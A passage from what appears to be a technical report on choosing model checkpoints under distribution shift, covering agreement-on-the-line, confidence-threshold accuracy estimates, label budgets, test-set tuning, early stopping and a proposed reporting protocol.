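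Wenzel and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the poor results of leave-one-domain-out validation in DomainBed, but the two procedures differ. Leave-one-domain-out validation chooses settings using models trained on less data, then trains a new model without testing it on an unseen domain, whereas Wenzel and colleagues scored the model they would deploy. Their networks differed in architecture, settings and training length, so the advantage may be smaller among neighbouring checkpoints of one run. The gF1 rule, a related idea that uses noisy web images as an extra check during fine-tuning, did help within single runs.

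### Agreement on unlabelled target images

Unlabelled target images are often easy to get, since a deployed system receives them all the time. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use them to estimate target accuracy from how often pairs of networks give the same answer. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Run several networks on held-out source images and on unlabelled target images.
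2. For each pair of networks, compute the share of images on which they agree, separately for the two sets.
3. Convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a line that predicts target agreement from source agreement.
4. Put a network's source accuracy into the same line to estimate its target accuracy.

Baek and colleagues found that, for neural networks, the line for agreement also fits accuracy whenever source and target accuracy have a strong linear relation, though nothing guarantees this. For 50 pretrained models on ImageNetV2, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309. The agreement line, which needs no target labels, had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274.

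The probit of 76% source accuracy is 0.706. The agreement line gives 0.972 × 0.706 − 0.274 = 0.412, which converts back to an estimated target accuracy of 66.0%. The accuracy line gives 64.0%, so the estimate is two points too high. Baek and colleagues report average errors of at most two points on datasets where the relation holds.

The method can also show when it is likely to fail. On Camelyon17, source accuracy explained only 26% of the variation in target accuracy, and source agreement explained 23% of the variation in target agreement. A team could calculate the second figure without labels and conclude that source accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy at the new hospital. On the iWildCam wildlife photographs, the two lines had slopes of 0.70 and 0.41, so estimates from the agreement line would be unreliable.

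Using a single line to choose a checkpoint always gives the same choice as source validation, because the line's estimate of target accuracy rises with source accuracy. A team can use the line to estimate roughly how large the gap is and to check whether the usual trend holds. But they can't use it to detect the changes in effective robustness that make source and target accuracy peak at different checkpoints in a run.

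### Confidence thresholds

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence, which can rank checkpoints differently than source accuracy does. A classifier gives each answer a confidence, usually the probability of its top class. The method sets a threshold so that the share of source images with confidence above it equals the model's source accuracy. The share of target images above the same threshold is the estimated target accuracy.

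In this example, the team has 2,000 unlabelled sketches and the two checkpoints from the start of this report, which have source accuracies of 75% and 76%. The thresholds and counts are invented.

| Checkpoint | Source accuracy | Threshold exceeded by that share of source images | Sketches above the threshold | Estimated target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 75% | 0.58 | 540 | 27% |
| 30 | 76% | 0.66 | 480 | 24% |

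The team would deploy checkpoint 18, which they would not choose based on source validation. Each checkpoint needs its own confidence threshold, because later checkpoints are often more confident on all images.

The method fails if the relationship between a model's confidence and its accuracy is different on the target. If checkpoint 30 became confident about another 100 sketches that it misclassifies, its estimated accuracy would rise to 29% and the team would choose it, although its true accuracy had not changed.

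Garg and colleagues tested the method on many shifts, including ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, and found it two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. Those tests measure how well it estimates a model's accuracy, which is easier than picking between checkpoints half a point apart. Estimates that are off by two points are useful for that choice only if the error is about the same for both checkpoints. The errors may well be similar for neighbouring checkpoints, but the tests don't establish this.

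Unlabelled images can't remove the basic uncertainty either. The two targets in Liu and colleagues' proof contain the same image, so seeing it without its label wouldn't help. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that target accuracy can be worked out for any classifier only if assumptions about the shift, together with the source data and unlabelled target images, determine how the target images should be labelled. In their example, the same unlabelled images could result from a change in how common each class is or from a change in which images occur. The classifier's accuracy differs between the two cases, so any method that is right in one is wrong in the other.

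### How many labelled target images are enough

The number of labels needed to compare two checkpoints depends mostly on d, the share of images that exactly one of them gets right. The paired formula for the margin of error implies that, to detect a difference of one percentage point, a team needs about

n = z² × d / 0.01²

randomly chosen target images. The value of z depends on how sure the team wants to be. To pick the better checkpoint 90% of the time, z is 1.28. To have an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero, z is 2.80.

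| Share d | Images to pick the better one 90% of the time | Images for an 80% chance of a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 1,600 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 3,300 | 15,700 |

For AlexNet and its PAR version on ImageNet-Sketch, d was about 5%. Testing the checkpoints on separate samples would take far more images, about 39,000 for each checkpoint at an accuracy near 50%. When d is 10%, all 7,500 images of ImageNet-A are slightly too few for an 80% chance of a clear result.

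A team can save most of the labelling work by running both checkpoints on the unlabelled sample and labelling only the images where their predictions differ. Where the predictions match, both checkpoints are right or both are wrong, so the label can't affect the comparison. If the predictions differ on 15% of 7,800 images, only about 1,200 need labels. These labels give the difference in accuracy between the checkpoints, but measuring the accuracy of either one requires labels for a random sample of all the images.

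Comparing thirty checkpoints this way would require more labels and make the top score more likely to be due to luck. It is better to shortlist two or three that are far apart in the run, such as the starting model, an early checkpoint and the one with the best source accuracy. A team with thousands of labelled target images should also consider training on some of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons in practice would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons.

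### Tuning on the four test sets

Researchers who work with ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet have all the labels. If they try twenty settings and publish the best ImageNet-R score, they have used ImageNet-R as a validation set. The published score then overestimates what the method achieves without target labels.

Choosing a model by its test-set accuracy can raise the reported score through luck and through a real fit to the kind of images in the test set. Luck inflates the highest of any set of noisy scores, and that part of the gain would disappear on newly collected paintings and toys. A learning rate or mixing weight chosen on ImageNet-R may also be better for renditions in general, and that advantage would carry over to new ones, but a team without labelled renditions could not have found it. In DomainBed, oracle selection, which uses target labels, added 1.9 points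 on average for ordinary training, which roughly indicates the size of the two effects combined.

Selecting a checkpoint on one of the four sets can also affect results on the others. ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so tuning on one and testing on the other means that some of the test images were already used for tuning. Researchers who want to tune on a shifted set, which Wenzel and colleagues' results support, could use these two for tuning and keep ImageNet-A and ObjectNet for the final test, or do the reverse.

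Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle results as a research tool if researchers label them as such and limit access to the target. They allowed 20 queries per training method, one for each combination of settings, and no early stopping on target data. They also suggest adding random noise to each reported accuracy to make tuning to the particular test images harder. With so few queries, oracle selection can do worse than source validation. On Office-Home, ordinary training scored 67.1% with oracle selection and 67.5% with source validation.

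A whole research field's repeated use of these test sets is harder to control, because researchers adopt methods that did well on them in earlier papers. Models rank in nearly the same order on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, which suggests that such reuse did little harm on ImageNet. This is somewhat reassuring, but most of the shifted sets are smaller, so the result may not carry over to them.

### Separating selection from stopping

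Early stopping uses source validation to decide both when to end the run and which checkpoint to keep. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested separating these decisions. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200, and small networks on 26 tabular datasets. For each run, they compared choosing a checkpoint after the full run with stopping after 20 epochs without improvement.

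The shortfall is the gap between the chosen checkpoint's test score and the best test score in the full run, as a share of that best score. The table shows the 95th percentile of this shortfall, which one run in twenty exceeds, for checkpoints chosen by validation accuracy and scored by test accuracy. C-Loss is an alternative training loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

| Data and training loss | Choice after the full run | Early stopping |
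|---|---|---|
| Images, cross-entropy | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Images, C-Loss | 5.1% | 14.0% |
| Tables, cross-entropy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Tables, C-Loss | 7.8% | 47.7% |

The same measure was much better at ranking finished checkpoints than at deciding when to stop training. A short plateau can end a run that would have improved later. With C-Loss on images and macro-F1 (a score that weights all classes equally) as both criterion and goal, the shortfall rose from 3.7% when ranking finished checkpoints to 97.2% when deciding when to stop.

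The choice of criterion mattered even without early stopping. For image networks trained with cross-entropy, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation cross-entropy gave a shortfall of 18.3%, about ten times the shortfall from choosing by validation accuracy. A network's loss can get worse while its accuracy improves, because a few very confident mistakes raise the average loss.

The test images in this study came from the same distribution as the training images, so the figures don't measure selection regret under a shift. Stopping a run early under a shift still risks missing a late peak in target accuracy, like those in Sakai and colleagues' experiments, although an early peak would be among the saved checkpoints. Apicella and colleagues' results favour training for a fixed length, saving checkpoints throughout, and choosing one afterwards.

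### A reporting protocol

A study of checkpoint selection on these test sets should let readers see what source validation would have chosen and what that choice cost. For this it needs to publish:

1. The selection rule, fixed before anyone looks at target scores. It should specify the source images used, the measure, how to break ties, and how the settings were chosen. If the researchers changed the rule after seeing target results, they should say so, as Liu and colleagues do for one part of theirs.
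2. The planned length of the run, any stopping rule, and the steps at which checkpoints were saved. Fine-tuning runs need several checkpoints within the first epoch, and the starting model should count as checkpoint zero if it can already classify the images.
3. Source and target accuracy at every checkpoint, with a separate curve for each target set. An average over the four sets can hide peaks at different times.
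4. The class list for each target set, and source accuracy on the same classes with the model's answers restricted to them. The selection rule should still use whatever source accuracy a real team would use, which may cover all 1,000 classes.
5. The checkpoint chosen by source validation, the last checkpoint and the oracle checkpoint, with the accuracy of all three on every set. Oracle results need a clear label and the number of times the researchers consulted target labels.
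6. Selection regret, measured on target images that played no part in finding the oracle checkpoint.
7. Results for each of several seeds, including the peak times. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, since a method can also win through a lucky search for settings.
8. Paired 95% intervals for differences between checkpoints, and a separate measure of variation between runs. The share of runs that lose a point or more belongs beside the mean, because a rule can raise the average and still be a bad bet for a team that will train only once.
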